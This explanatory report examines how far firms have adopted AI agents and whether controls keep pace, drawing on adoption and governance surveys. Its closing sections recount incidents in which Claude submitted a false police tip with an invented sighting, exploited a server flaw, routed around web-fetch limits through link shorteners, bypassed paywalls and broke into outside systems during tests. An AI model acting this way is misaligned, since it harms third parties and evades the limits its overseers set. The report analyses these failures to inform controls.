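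It needed many rules. A model scores how likely each change is to cause an incident, and by default only the safest 5% of changes by human authors qualify. For Meta's AI coding tool, each set of instructions for a type of change must qualify separately, with no incidents in the past 60 days and few reversals, and it can put only a limited number of changes into use each day. An AI reviewer must then be highly confident that every part of the change is of a safe kind. Some areas are excluded, including code covered by financial-reporting law, and each organization within Meta sets its own risk threshold.

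Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of that difference must come from selection, since the system accepts only changes that look safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the flagged group's rate, even without any review. The results show that Meta can identify low-risk work, as the redesign requires, but not that automatic review is as good as human review.

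In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past code changes from public projects and 800 from one large company, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. On the public code, the best AI reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, up from 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that came to light only after the code was in use. This is a good argument for using both human and AI reviewers, since each caught bugs that the other missed.

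The same reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code, where more of the bugs could be recognized only by someone who knew the rest of the project. This limits what a vendor can provide by default, because the firm has to write down that knowledge and give it to the tool. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Cloudflare, HubSpot and other companies built their own review tools after finding that custom tools worked better than a vendor's. Uber's tool estimates the risk of each change and directs reviewers' attention to the risky ones.

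Software development is probably the easiest work to reorganize this way, because developers can run automatic tests, reverse most changes and consult years of records on what went wrong. An insurer that uses AI agents to settle claims has no test that shows whether a settlement was fair. Software could confirm that the policy was in force and the amount was under a limit, but someone would first have to write down what counts as a routine claim. Claims staff would then handle the exceptions and regularly check a random sample of the rest.

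## How far have firms gone in using AI agents and redesigning work around them?

About a quarter of American firms now use AI, but most of them have changed little else to accommodate it. Agents are less common and are concentrated in large companies, 40% of which had moved them beyond the pilot stage by mid-2026. Step 4 of the argument, that firms deploy agents before they redesign work, is well supported for AI in general. It is likely but unproven for agents, because nobody has published figures on whether the companies using agents have also redesigned work.

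"AI adoption" in a headline can mean that a firm uses AI at all, that its employees use it often, that agents act on their own, or that the firm has reorganized work. Estimates of how far firms have gone differ greatly depending on which of these is measured.

| What researchers asked about | Latest figure | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI by the firm in the past two weeks | 24.6% | US employers, about October 2026 |
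| Daily use of AI by the employee | 16% | US employees, August 2026 |
| AI agents beyond the pilot stage | 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 22% of smaller ones | People at organizations in 97 countries, May–June 2026 |
| Fundamentally redesigned workflows | About 28% of organizations that use AI | The same people |

### Counting firms that use AI

The official US figure for business use of AI comes from a Census Bureau survey of about 1.2 million employers, each asked every 12 weeks in rotation. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services". It then replaced that phrase with "any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A bakery that has ChatGPT write its advertisements would probably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

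Under the old wording, the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The first result under the new wording was 17.3%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share then stayed between 17% and 20% until May 2026. By early October it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Bureau's data. Later results may not be quite comparable, because an executive order led the Bureau to change its wording again on October 19. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

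The survey counts all firms equally, regardless of size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. Their data came from a longer set of questions that the Bureau added from November 2025 to February 2026. Only about 10% of the businesses replied, or about 117,000.

Other sources give much higher numbers. According to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, an investor's guide to these statistics, gives the exact figure as 55.9% and explains that it covers customers of Ramp, a spending-management platform for businesses. The figure can include businesses that hardly use the AI they pay for, and it leaves out those that use only free tools.

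Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The consulting firm McKinsey put the share at nearly nine in ten in a survey of 1,719 people, more than a third of whom worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue. These figures can all be right because they describe different groups of firms. Only the Census Bureau set out to represent ordinary American employers, most of which are small.

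### Which firms are ahead

AI use is highest among large firms and lowest among firms with five to nine employees. Willison averaged the Census results over the six surveys to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of firms with 100 to 249, 21.1% of firms with five to nine, and 23.3% of firms with one to four.

The information, finance and professional services sectors are well ahead of others in using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts use at 50 to 60% among the very large firms in those sectors. Employees report the same pattern. In Gallup's running poll results, *Artificial Intelligence*, 44% of workers in technology said they used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8 to 17% in all other sectors.

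Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms and more productive firms used AI more. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations, were larger and more valuable than those that did not, and spent more on research and overhead. Bounfour and colleagues treated overhead spending as a sign of organizational capital, so the early buyers may be unusually well prepared to reorganize. But some of the companies counted as non-buyers probably use a rival's product, which blurs the comparison.

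### How often employees use AI

More than half of American employees use AI at work, but most of them don't use it every day. Gallup found that in August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, based on a sample of 23,068, reported 45%, 23% and 10% for August 2025.

The share of working time spent using AI is smaller still. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of those with jobs said they used generative AI for work, but they used it for only 6.3% of all working hours. The estimated time saved was 2.2% of hours. Executives don't seem to be much heavier users, since those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged 1.5 hours a week.

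Most of this use consists of employees asking AI for help. Among employees who use AI, Gallup found that 51% use it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research, but only 16% for automation. An employee who asks a chatbot to edit a report is not using an agent, and the firm needs few of the controls that an AI agent that issues refunds would require.

### Use that starts with employees

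Some AI use happens without any decision by management. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that nationally, 17.9% of firms answering the Census Bureau's longer questionnaire said the business used AI, while 22.6% said their employees used it to help with work tasks. Part of the gap arises because the first question covered two weeks and the second covered six months.

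A comparison between surveys suggests a larger gap. In November 2025, 40.7% of working adults in the population survey said they used generative AI for work. At about that time, firms that reported using AI employed only 32% of workers. Even if everyone at those firms used it, about nine in every hundred workers must have been using it at employers that did not report any use. Some of them work for public bodies, which business surveys leave out, and the person who fills in the form at a large firm may not know what everyone is doing. These explanations could shrink the gap but probably not close it, because many people at firms that use AI don't use it themselves.

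Firms can buy AI tools before managers have decided what the tools are for. In August 2026, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organization had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so, which means at least 23% had seen AI integrated without hearing a clear plan. In organizations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives.

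### Agents that act on their own

Census Bureau figures can't show how many firms use AI agents. Until October 2026, the Bureau's question listed "virtual agents" among its examples of AI, along with voice recognition, and a simple chatbot would count as a virtual agent.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey that asked about agents directly. The survey defined them as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which is close to the definition used here. Respondents could say that their organization was experimenting with agents, piloting them, or "scaling" them, meaning extending their use within at least one business function. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22%.

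Agents have not spread far inside those companies. No more than 12% of organizations were scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or human resources. A year earlier, the maximum was 10%, and most organizations that were scaling agents were doing so in only one or two functions (McKinsey, 2025). Scaling was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering in 2026.

Usage records provide a check that doesn't depend on managers' memories. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise output, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Organizations that had already signed up by June 2025 raised their output nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. Almost all of it was ordinary ChatGPT use rather than agents' work.

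The records behind that finding leave out agents that firms build themselves on OpenAI's models, which is how a company would probably set up a refund agent. They also end in March 2026, and companies may have used coding agents much more since then. All five researchers are employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, which has little to gain from understating the use of agents.

The Census questionnaire also asked what AI had done to employees' tasks. Among firms that used AI, 10.1% (fewer than 2% of all firms) said it had replaced a task that an employee used to do, and about half chose none of the listed effects. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms used AI only to help employees with their tasks, but that percentage must exclude the half that reported no effect.

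### Has anyone redesigned the work?

McKinsey also asked whether organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI. Nearly three-quarters of its "high performers" said yes, up from 55% a year earlier, compared with a quarter of the rest. High performers are companies whose respondents credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its value significant. Across the 92 high performers and 1,429 others, about 28% said yes.

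That figure is probably too high. Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 44% were C-level executives, and someone who ordered a redesign may consider it more complete than the people who work with the result. McKinsey's phrase also does not specify how many workflows an organization must change, so redesigning one would be enough to answer yes.

Employees describe less change. In May 2026 Gallup asked people whose organizations had adopted AI whether it had transformed how work gets done there, and 14% strongly agreed, up from about one in ten in February (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). These figures leave out people who agreed less strongly. In the Census data, most firms that used AI had made no operational changes to support it. The few that had mostly developed new workflows or trained their staff. Deep integration is also rare among large listed companies,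 at 11% of the S&P 500 in 2025 by Yu and colleagues' measure.

The share of McKinsey's respondents who credit AI with any effect on operating profit was 37% in 2026, about the same as in 2025, although many more large companies were scaling agents. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. However, 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

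The redesign explanation predicts that in firms that have not reorganized, individual workers' gains will not show up in the accounts. A simpler possibility is that the gains are too small to detect. If AI saves 2.2% of working hours, most firms would have trouble seeing the effect in their profits, however well they had organized the work.

### How fast each measure is growing

The speed of adoption varies even more across measures than its level does. The table gives each measure's doubling time, assuming a constant growth rate. For example, Gallup's figure for daily use rose from 10% to 16% in 12 months, so its doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln(16/10), or about 18 months.

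| Measure | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees using AI at least a few times a year | 45%, August 2025 | 53%, August 2026 | 51 months |
| Working adults using generative AI for work | 40.7%, November 2025 | 45.2%, May 2026 | 40 months |
| Employees using AI a few times a week or more | 23%, August 2025 | 32%, August 2026 | 25 months |
| Firms using AI in any function | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, about October 2026 | 21 months |
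| Employees using AI daily | 10%, August 2025 | 16%, August 2026 | 18 months |
| Large companies scaling agents | 27%, mid-2025 | 40%, mid-2026 | 18 months |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (old wording) | 6%, October 2024 | 10%, October 2025 | 16 months |
| ChatGPT Enterprise output, existing customers | 1, June 2025 | Nearly 4, March 2026 | 4.5 months |
| ChatGPT Enterprise output, all customers | 1, June 2025 | About 7, March 2026 | 3 months |

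The percentages can't keep growing at these rates. Gallup also rounds to whole numbers, so the true doubling time for daily use could be anywhere from 15 to 21 months. The old Census series can be checked against *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), which calculated growth of 68% in the year to September 2025, also a doubling time of 16 months. Growth under the new Census wording was uneven, with almost five of the seven percentage points coming after early May.

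AI use is growing much faster than the number of people using it. Token output from existing ChatGPT customers doubled about every four and a half months, while the share of employees using AI daily took four times as long to double. Output somewhat exaggerates the change in work, because a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens for the same request.

These differences affect how much of agents' activity would lack working controls. With a control lag of 12 months, the share would be 37% if activity doubles every 18 months and 84% if it doubles every 4.5 months. The usage records describe mostly chat, so the higher number is not an estimate for agents. But if agents' work grows as fast as ChatGPT use has, a count of companies could badly understate how much of it lacks working controls.

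There is no such series for redesign. The rise from 55% to nearly three-quarters covers only the high performers, a group limited to companies that are profiting from AI.

### Does deployment come before redesign?

Firms have forecast their use of AI much better than its effects on their organizations. In late April 2026, 23% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by early October 24.6% were. But 32% of the people McKinsey surveyed in 2025 expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce over the following year, and in 2026 only 14% said it had. The number of employees is a crude measure of reorganization, since a firm can change everyone's job without dismissing anyone. Still, AI use grew about as expected while staffing changed much less than expected, which fits step 4.

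The same survey can't show whether step 4 holds for agents. Among the companies that were not high performers, 20% were scaling software coding agents, 15% were scaling other AI agents, and 25% had redesigned workflows. McKinsey's report doesn't give the overlap, so for each kind of agent, anywhere from none to all of the companies scaling it could have redesigned workflows. High performers were more likely than others both to scale agents and to redesign workflows, which suggests that the two go together to some extent, at least where companies are benefiting from AI.

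One company can use AI in dozens of ways, so Castellacci (2026) argues in *From the firm- to the application-level* that researchers should count applications instead of firms. He defines an application as one technology used in one business function for one purpose. He classifies each by how new it is, whether the firm built or bought it, what type of AI it uses, and whether the aim is efficiency, sales or new knowledge. Only four of the 44 studies he reviewed recorded the aim.

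His opening example is the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of its own notes on past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors could buy the same assistant but not the notes. KPMG put considerable work into this one application, mainly in choosing which documents to include, but the example doesn't show how it uses AI elsewhere. A survey of firms would record only that KPMG uses AI.

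Counting applications suits the question of safety because the control lag also applies to one kind of work at a time. It also draws attention to what Castellacci calls internalisation, where a firm builds AI in-house that it could have bought. Surveys of adoption tend to miss this use. A similar practice is already common with ordinary software. About 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. A firm that builds its own agent instead of buying one has to create the controls that a vendor would have built in.

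Most firms have probably not given agents much dangerous work before redesigning, because they have given agents little work of any kind. Their employees use AI mainly to write and search. The firms that could be in trouble are a smaller group of mostly large companies, and IT is one of the areas where they use agents most. Even if customers never see its work, an IT agent can have permission to change systems that every other department depends on. The update agent in the six cyber agencies' example had that kind of access when it deleted the firewall logs.

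## Are controls trailing agents inside firms now?

Yes, controls trail AI agents in most firms that let them make important decisions. In a survey published in December 2026, 41% of organizations allowed this, but only 6% could monitor most of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker, because survey sponsors have rarely asked the same question twice. Evidence of serious harm is also thin. Many firms report incidents, but the incidents with the fullest public records happened while developers or a government institute were testing models, and the safeguards that failed were mostly simple.

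### What the surveys asked

Deloitte's figure of 21% with mature agent governance is based on respondents' judgments of their own organizations, though Deloitte gives examples of what mature governance includes, such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. All the respondents worked directly on their organizations' AI programs. They answered in August and September 2025, according to a summary of Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), so the result is more than a year old.

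Surveys differ widely on how many firms use agents. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 92% of executives surveyed in March 2026 said agents were in moderate or widespread use at their organizations. About six months earlier, a Deloitte survey found that 23% were using agents at least moderately, according to Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents but only a few have*. Use can't have quadrupled in half a year. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, named Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples of agents, and many employees use these tools only to draft text or suggest code.

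EY, an accounting and consulting firm, published two surveys. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarizes the first, a September survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. The second, run with the research company Oxford Economics, covered 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, according to *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026).

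Software companies paid for three more surveys. In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research company, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security. In *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, Palmer (2026) describes a survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering by Splunk, a monitoring-software company owned by Cisco. According to Security Buzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight*, AvePoint, which sells data-management software, surveyed 750 leaders responsible for information management, data security or AI.

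The research company Vanson Bourne surveyed the largest sample, 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, quotes the head of Avanade, an IT consulting firm, on the results.

| Survey | Who answered | A main result on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, August–September 2025 | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries | 21% have a mature model for governing agents |
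| Okta, March 2026 | 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries | 34% always apply the same security controls to agents as to people |
| EMA, published by September 2026 | 202 technology and security leaders | 47% have no reliable inventory of agents |
| EY, September 2026 | 202 decision-makers at large US public companies | 26% can't detect unauthorized agents |
| Splunk, October 2026 | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | 38% have no clear owner for monitoring AI |
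| Vanson Bourne, November 2026 | 3,600 managers at large companies | 87% need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI |
| AvePoint, 2026 | 750 data, security and AI leaders | 21% can't tell whether employees build agents with unapproved tools |
| EY and Oxford Economics, December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | 6% can monitor, detect and recover across most or all agents |

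Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they found. Their figures may still be right, but a sponsor chooses the questions, and some questions have only one likely answer. Few managers, for example, would deny that their company needs better control of AI. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% said that AI projects needed faster authorization, and 91% of those respondents also wanted more effective control.

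Vanson Bourne also asked whether AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% of managers said it could. One of the five was robotic process automation, which follows steps a programmer fixed in advance. Companies buy it because it runs without approval, so a high figure for it is not alarming and is weak evidence about agents.

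### What two totals can show

Deloitte's totals, 23% using agents and 21% with mature governance, don't show whether the same firms are in both groups. They therefore don't establish that governance has almost caught up, or that 79% of firms using agents lack it.

If 23 of 100 companies use agents and 21 have mature governance, the share of agent users without mature governance could be anywhere from 9% (2 of 23, if all 21 use agents) to 100% (if none of them do). If governance is unrelated to agent use, the share is 79%. The true share is probably lower than that, since a company has more reason to write rules for agents once it has some, but the totals alone can't narrow the range.

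One of Deloitte's summaries gives the 21% as a share of the companies that plan to use agents, about 74 of the 100. On that basis, only 15 or 16 of the 100 would have mature governance, and at least 32% of current users would lack it.

In general, if a share *u* of firms use agents and a smaller share *m* have controls, the share of users without controls is at least

1 − m/u

The upper limit is 100% when *u* and *m* sum to 1 or less, because the two groups might then not overlap. The lower limit becomes informative when use is much more common than controls.

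| Totals | Use agents | Have the controls | Users without them, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 21% of all companies | 23% | 21% | 9% |
| Deloitte, 21% of companies planning to use agents | 23% | 15.5% | 32% |
| Deloitte's forecast for 2027, if governance stays the same | 74% | 21% | 72% |
| EY, December 2026 | 41% (for material decisions) | 6% | 85% |

EY's December survey, reported in *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), gives by far the tightest limit on how many organizations with decision-making agents could have full controls. In the survey, 41% of organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Even if every organization with full controls were in that group, about 85% of the group (35 of the 41 percentage points) would still lack them. Rounding could change the 85% by only a point or two.

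But EY counted an organization as having full controls only if it could monitor, detect and recover across most or all of its agents. A company that closely watched the three agents that approve payments but ignored forty that sort documents would fail this test. So the 85% is the share of organizations without such broad coverage, and the share whose important decisions are unprotected could be much smaller.

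EY's September survey avoids the problem of separate totals. Neely reports that 91% of companies were piloting or deploying agents, and about half of those had not updated their governance for the risks of agents. Updating governance is a much easier standard to meet than full coverage, since it may only mean adding a page to a policy. Some of these companies were only running pilots, which may need little governance. Still, the survey is direct evidence that many large companies start using agents before they have written rules for them.

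### Which controls are missing

If controls were scarce mainly because they require reorganization, we would expect firms to have the quick ones and lack the slow ones. EMA's survey is the best test of this because it asked about each control separately. The third column shows how quick the nearest equivalent control was in the earlier comparison. The slow controls there were those that need people in other departments to change how they work.

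| Control | Firms that have it | Expected speed |
|---|---|---|
| A unique identity for every agent, enforced | 54.5% | Days |
| A full record of one agent's past 30 days, easy to produce | About 54% | Days |
| A reliable inventory of agents | About 53% | Redesign |
| Access limited to what each agent needs | 32.7% | Redesign |
| Automatic detection and containment within minutes | 32.2% | Redesign |

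The pattern partly fits. About a third of firms had two of the slow controls, and just over half had the two quick ones. The inventory is an exception, though firms may have counted lists that omit agents employees set up privately. With only 202 respondents, the percentages could easily be off by seven points, even if the sample were random.

The low adoption of the quick controls is harder to explain. Nearly half of the firms had not given every agent its own identity, though a technical team can do this within days. Most of those firms, 32.2% of the whole sample, had a rule requiring it but didn't enforce it consistently, so reorganization can't be what delayed them.

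Haste may have caused controls to trail agents. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% of the decision-makers in EY's September survey knew of their organization bypassing governance to deploy AI faster. Some of the others may have been unaware of bypasses in their organizations. But in Vanson Bourne's survey, 45% of managers listed strong governance and access controls among their highest priorities, while only 26% listed deploying AI as fast as possible. Managers' stated priorities may differ from what they do when a deadline is close.

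Responsibility for monitoring seems to be an organizational problem. Besides the 38% with no clear owner, 42% of Splunk's respondents said their main difficulty in monitoring AI was that another team was responsible for it. Palmer explains that agents span software engineering, infrastructure and security, which are usually separate. Buying software would not settle which of these teams should act when an agent misbehaves. Splunk also found that 85% considered it important to see when AI makes things up, but only 58% said they could monitor for it effectively.

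Abandoned pilots leave a gap in controls that few firms may have expected. EMA found that firms had ended or indefinitely paused about 30% of their agent pilots. Firms had given many of these agents passwords and access to live systems, and never revoked them. An attacker can still get in through an unused agent, and once a firm drops a project, nobody is responsible for shutting the agent down.

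Missing controls also do less damage when firms delay deployment until the controls are in place. In AvePoint's survey, 86% of organizations had delayed agent projects because of concerns about data security and management. In EMA's survey, security was a major factor in 48.5% of stalled pilots. Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* reports that Deloitte's respondents described security reviews and compliance checks as central to moving a pilot into regular use. So in many firms the checks come before deployment, at least for projects that go through official channels.

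### Confidence and written policies

Executives' opinions of their firms' controls are a poor guide to the controls themselves. In EY's September survey, 98% of companies had a formal policy on AI governance, yet 26% couldn't detect unauthorized agents on their systems. EMA found that 94% of leaders were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed. Only 32.7% of firms limited access that way, so at least 61% of the sample were confident without having the control.

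AvePoint's results are similar. Nearly 83% of its respondents were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorized access to company data through AI. In the past year, 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had experienced such an incident. Confidence may therefore be slightly informative, but it is hard to tell how much without the rate among respondents who weren't confident.

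Okta found that 90% of executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organization used, while 52% of the office workers it surveyed had used AI tools without approval. The two groups didn't necessarily work for the same companies, and Okta recruited only workers who had recently used AI, so the 52% is probably too high for office workers in general. Comparisons between countries are more informative because Okta recruited workers the same way everywhere. Two-thirds of American workers had used unapproved tools, compared with under a third in France and Germany, where executives may be right to be confident.

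Of the workers who used unapproved tools, 80% said they did so because their own accounts were easier to use, and 57% because approval was too slow or difficult. Only 6% hadn't known they needed approval. A stricter policy would not help much if the employees who break the current one already know about it. These answers cover chatbots as well as agents, but an employee who connects an agent to a work mailbox has the same reasons.

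Since "mature" is also a self-rating, Deloitte's 21% is more likely too high than too low. The best a survey could do is ask for something respondents can check, such as the date someone last tested the off switch.

### Is the gap growing?

EY (2026) headlined its September results with the claim that the use of autonomous AI "outpaces oversight". A single survey can't show this, because it measures how common each is at only one moment. Showing that the gap is widening requires at least two surveys with the same questions and similar respondents.

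AvePoint comes closest. It ran surveys in 2025 and 2026, and some of the questions appear in both.

| AvePoint's respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can't tell whether employees use unapproved generative AI tools | 6.3% | 17.6% |
| Had at least one security incident involving generative AI | 75.1% | 89.5% |
| Have taken no action on their generative AI security concerns | 8.3% | 2.5% |

Visibility got worse while more organizations took some action, so controls seem to have spread without keeping up. There are other explanations. Leaders who have read about shadow AI may now admit uncertainty they once overlooked, and organizations that look harder for incidents find more of them. These questions are also about generative AI in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about agents.

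AvePoint asked respondents to estimate the change in agent use themselves. They said agents took part in 39.1% of work processes, up from 26.6% a year earlier, and expected 54.8% a year later. The past year's rise implies a doubling time of about 22 months, slightly slower than the spread of agents among large companies in McKinsey's surveys. These estimates depend on memory, and few managers would know the share of processes to a tenth of a percentage point.

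Okta's surveys point the other way, but most of the improvement they show could come from a change in the question's wording. In the previous survey, 91% of organizations used agents and only 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing "non-human identities", the logins that agents and other software use. In 2026, 92% used agents and 53% had an established strategy for deploying AI, which is much easier to have than a plan for managing thousands of machine logins.

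Under the exposure formula, one survey gives little information about the length of the control lag, because the lag also depends on how fast agents' activity grows. Even on the generous assumption that Deloitte's 21% is the share of agents' activity that working controls cover, the lag would be log₂(1/0.21), or about 2.25, times the doubling time. If activity doubles every 18 months, as the number of large companies scaling agents did, the lag would be over three years, longer than most firms have had agents. If activity doubles every four and a half months, as existing customers' ChatGPT output did, the lag would be about ten months.

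The evidence so far suggests that agents and their controls have both spread since 2025. The amount of agents' work without controls has probably grown too, which can happen even if the share covered by controls rises. It is not known whether that share has risen or fallen. Deloitte's survey is now in its eighth annual edition, and a repeat of its question about mature governance would help a great deal, but none has been published.

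### How much harm do firms report?

The share of firms reporting trouble with AI ranges from 29% to 88%, depending mostly on what counts as trouble.

| What the survey counted in the past year or so | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| An agent acted outside its intended scope, with measurable impact (EMA) | 29% |
| An AI incident with material negative effects (EY, September) | 36% |
| An AI-related security incident or close call (Okta) | 58% |
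| An agent acted outside its intended scope (EMA) | 65% |
| At least one security incident related to agents (AvePoint) | 88% |

AvePoint's list includes storing sensitive data improperly and setting up an unauthorized AI identity, neither of which necessarily causes a loss. EMA's two figures suggest that more than half of the firms whose agents overstepped noticed no measurable effect. Even the 29% is hard to judge, because "measurable" could mean an hour of lost work or a million dollars. None of the surveys reports the cost of an incident or how often employees or ordinary software cause the same kind of trouble.

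More importantly, none of these surveys has published a comparison of incident rates at firms with and without controls, so they can't show that missing controls cause harm. Vanson Bourne found that among companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems and 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Without figures for slower companies, these results can't show whether speed contributed.

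In EY's December survey, organizations with full controls were more likely to report greater savings than those without. But only about 105 organizations, 6% of the 1,754 surveyed, had full controls, and a company that manages its agents well probably manages its costs well too.

EY's September survey provides indirect evidence. Among companies that formally reviewed AI deployments, 92% found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed deployment decisions. If projects that skip review have similar problems, companies are deploying many flawed projects. But companies may choose their riskiest projects for review, in which case the average project would have fewer flaws.

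Mistakes also spread further when firms respond slowly. EMA found that 54.5% of firms needed hours and manual work to contain an agent that had overstepped. A refund agent that wrongly approves 20 claims an hour would make 100 bad payments in five hours, while automatic containment might stop it after two or three. Seven of the 202 firms most often heard first from a customer or partner that an agent had overstepped.

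### What happened when Claude reached real systems

The most detailed public accounts of agents going wrong come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Ordinary firms seldom publish anything comparable, partly because nobody requires them to. Anthropic's cases show which controls failed, but they can't show how often a firm's own agents misbehave, because most arose in testing, where agents often run without the safeguards that customers get.

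Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

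The best-known case began on July 18, when Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model reached a page that covered an unsolved murder and included a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

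Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Its model had sent the tip 81 days earlier. The police hadn't known about it. They found that it was marked as spam in the website's records and had never reached an investigator, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They criticized Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it.

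The missing control was a technical block on submitting forms, which would have been quick to add and would have worked whatever the instructions left out. Anthropic had a record of the run, but the record led to no warning for weeks. A spam label on someone else's website prevented the harm. Anthropic took months to notice the problem but needed very little time to stop it. It has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

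The link-shortening cases are more worrying for firms that rely on built-in controls. The fetch tool had a limit, and Claude found another way to the same page. Anthropic calls it persistence when the model works around a restriction because it can't complete a task as given. A payment cap would be difficult to evade this way if every payment goes through the same system. A list of approved websites is weaker, because there may be many routes to a page. Firms that use the quick controls have to check that the agent has no other way to do what those controls block.

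### Intrusions that nobody noticed

Four earlier incidents were more serious. Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake connected them to the open internet. The same outside partner built all four tests.

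Fortune (2026) reported in July on how the incidents affected outside companies. In one incident, a software package from Claude was live for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, from which Claude obtained and used credentials. In another incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise. None of the affected organizations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

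The testers relied on isolation as a control, and it failed because nobody checked it. Detection was also slow. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. The scan missed a group of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August, about seven months later. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other incident of similar severity.

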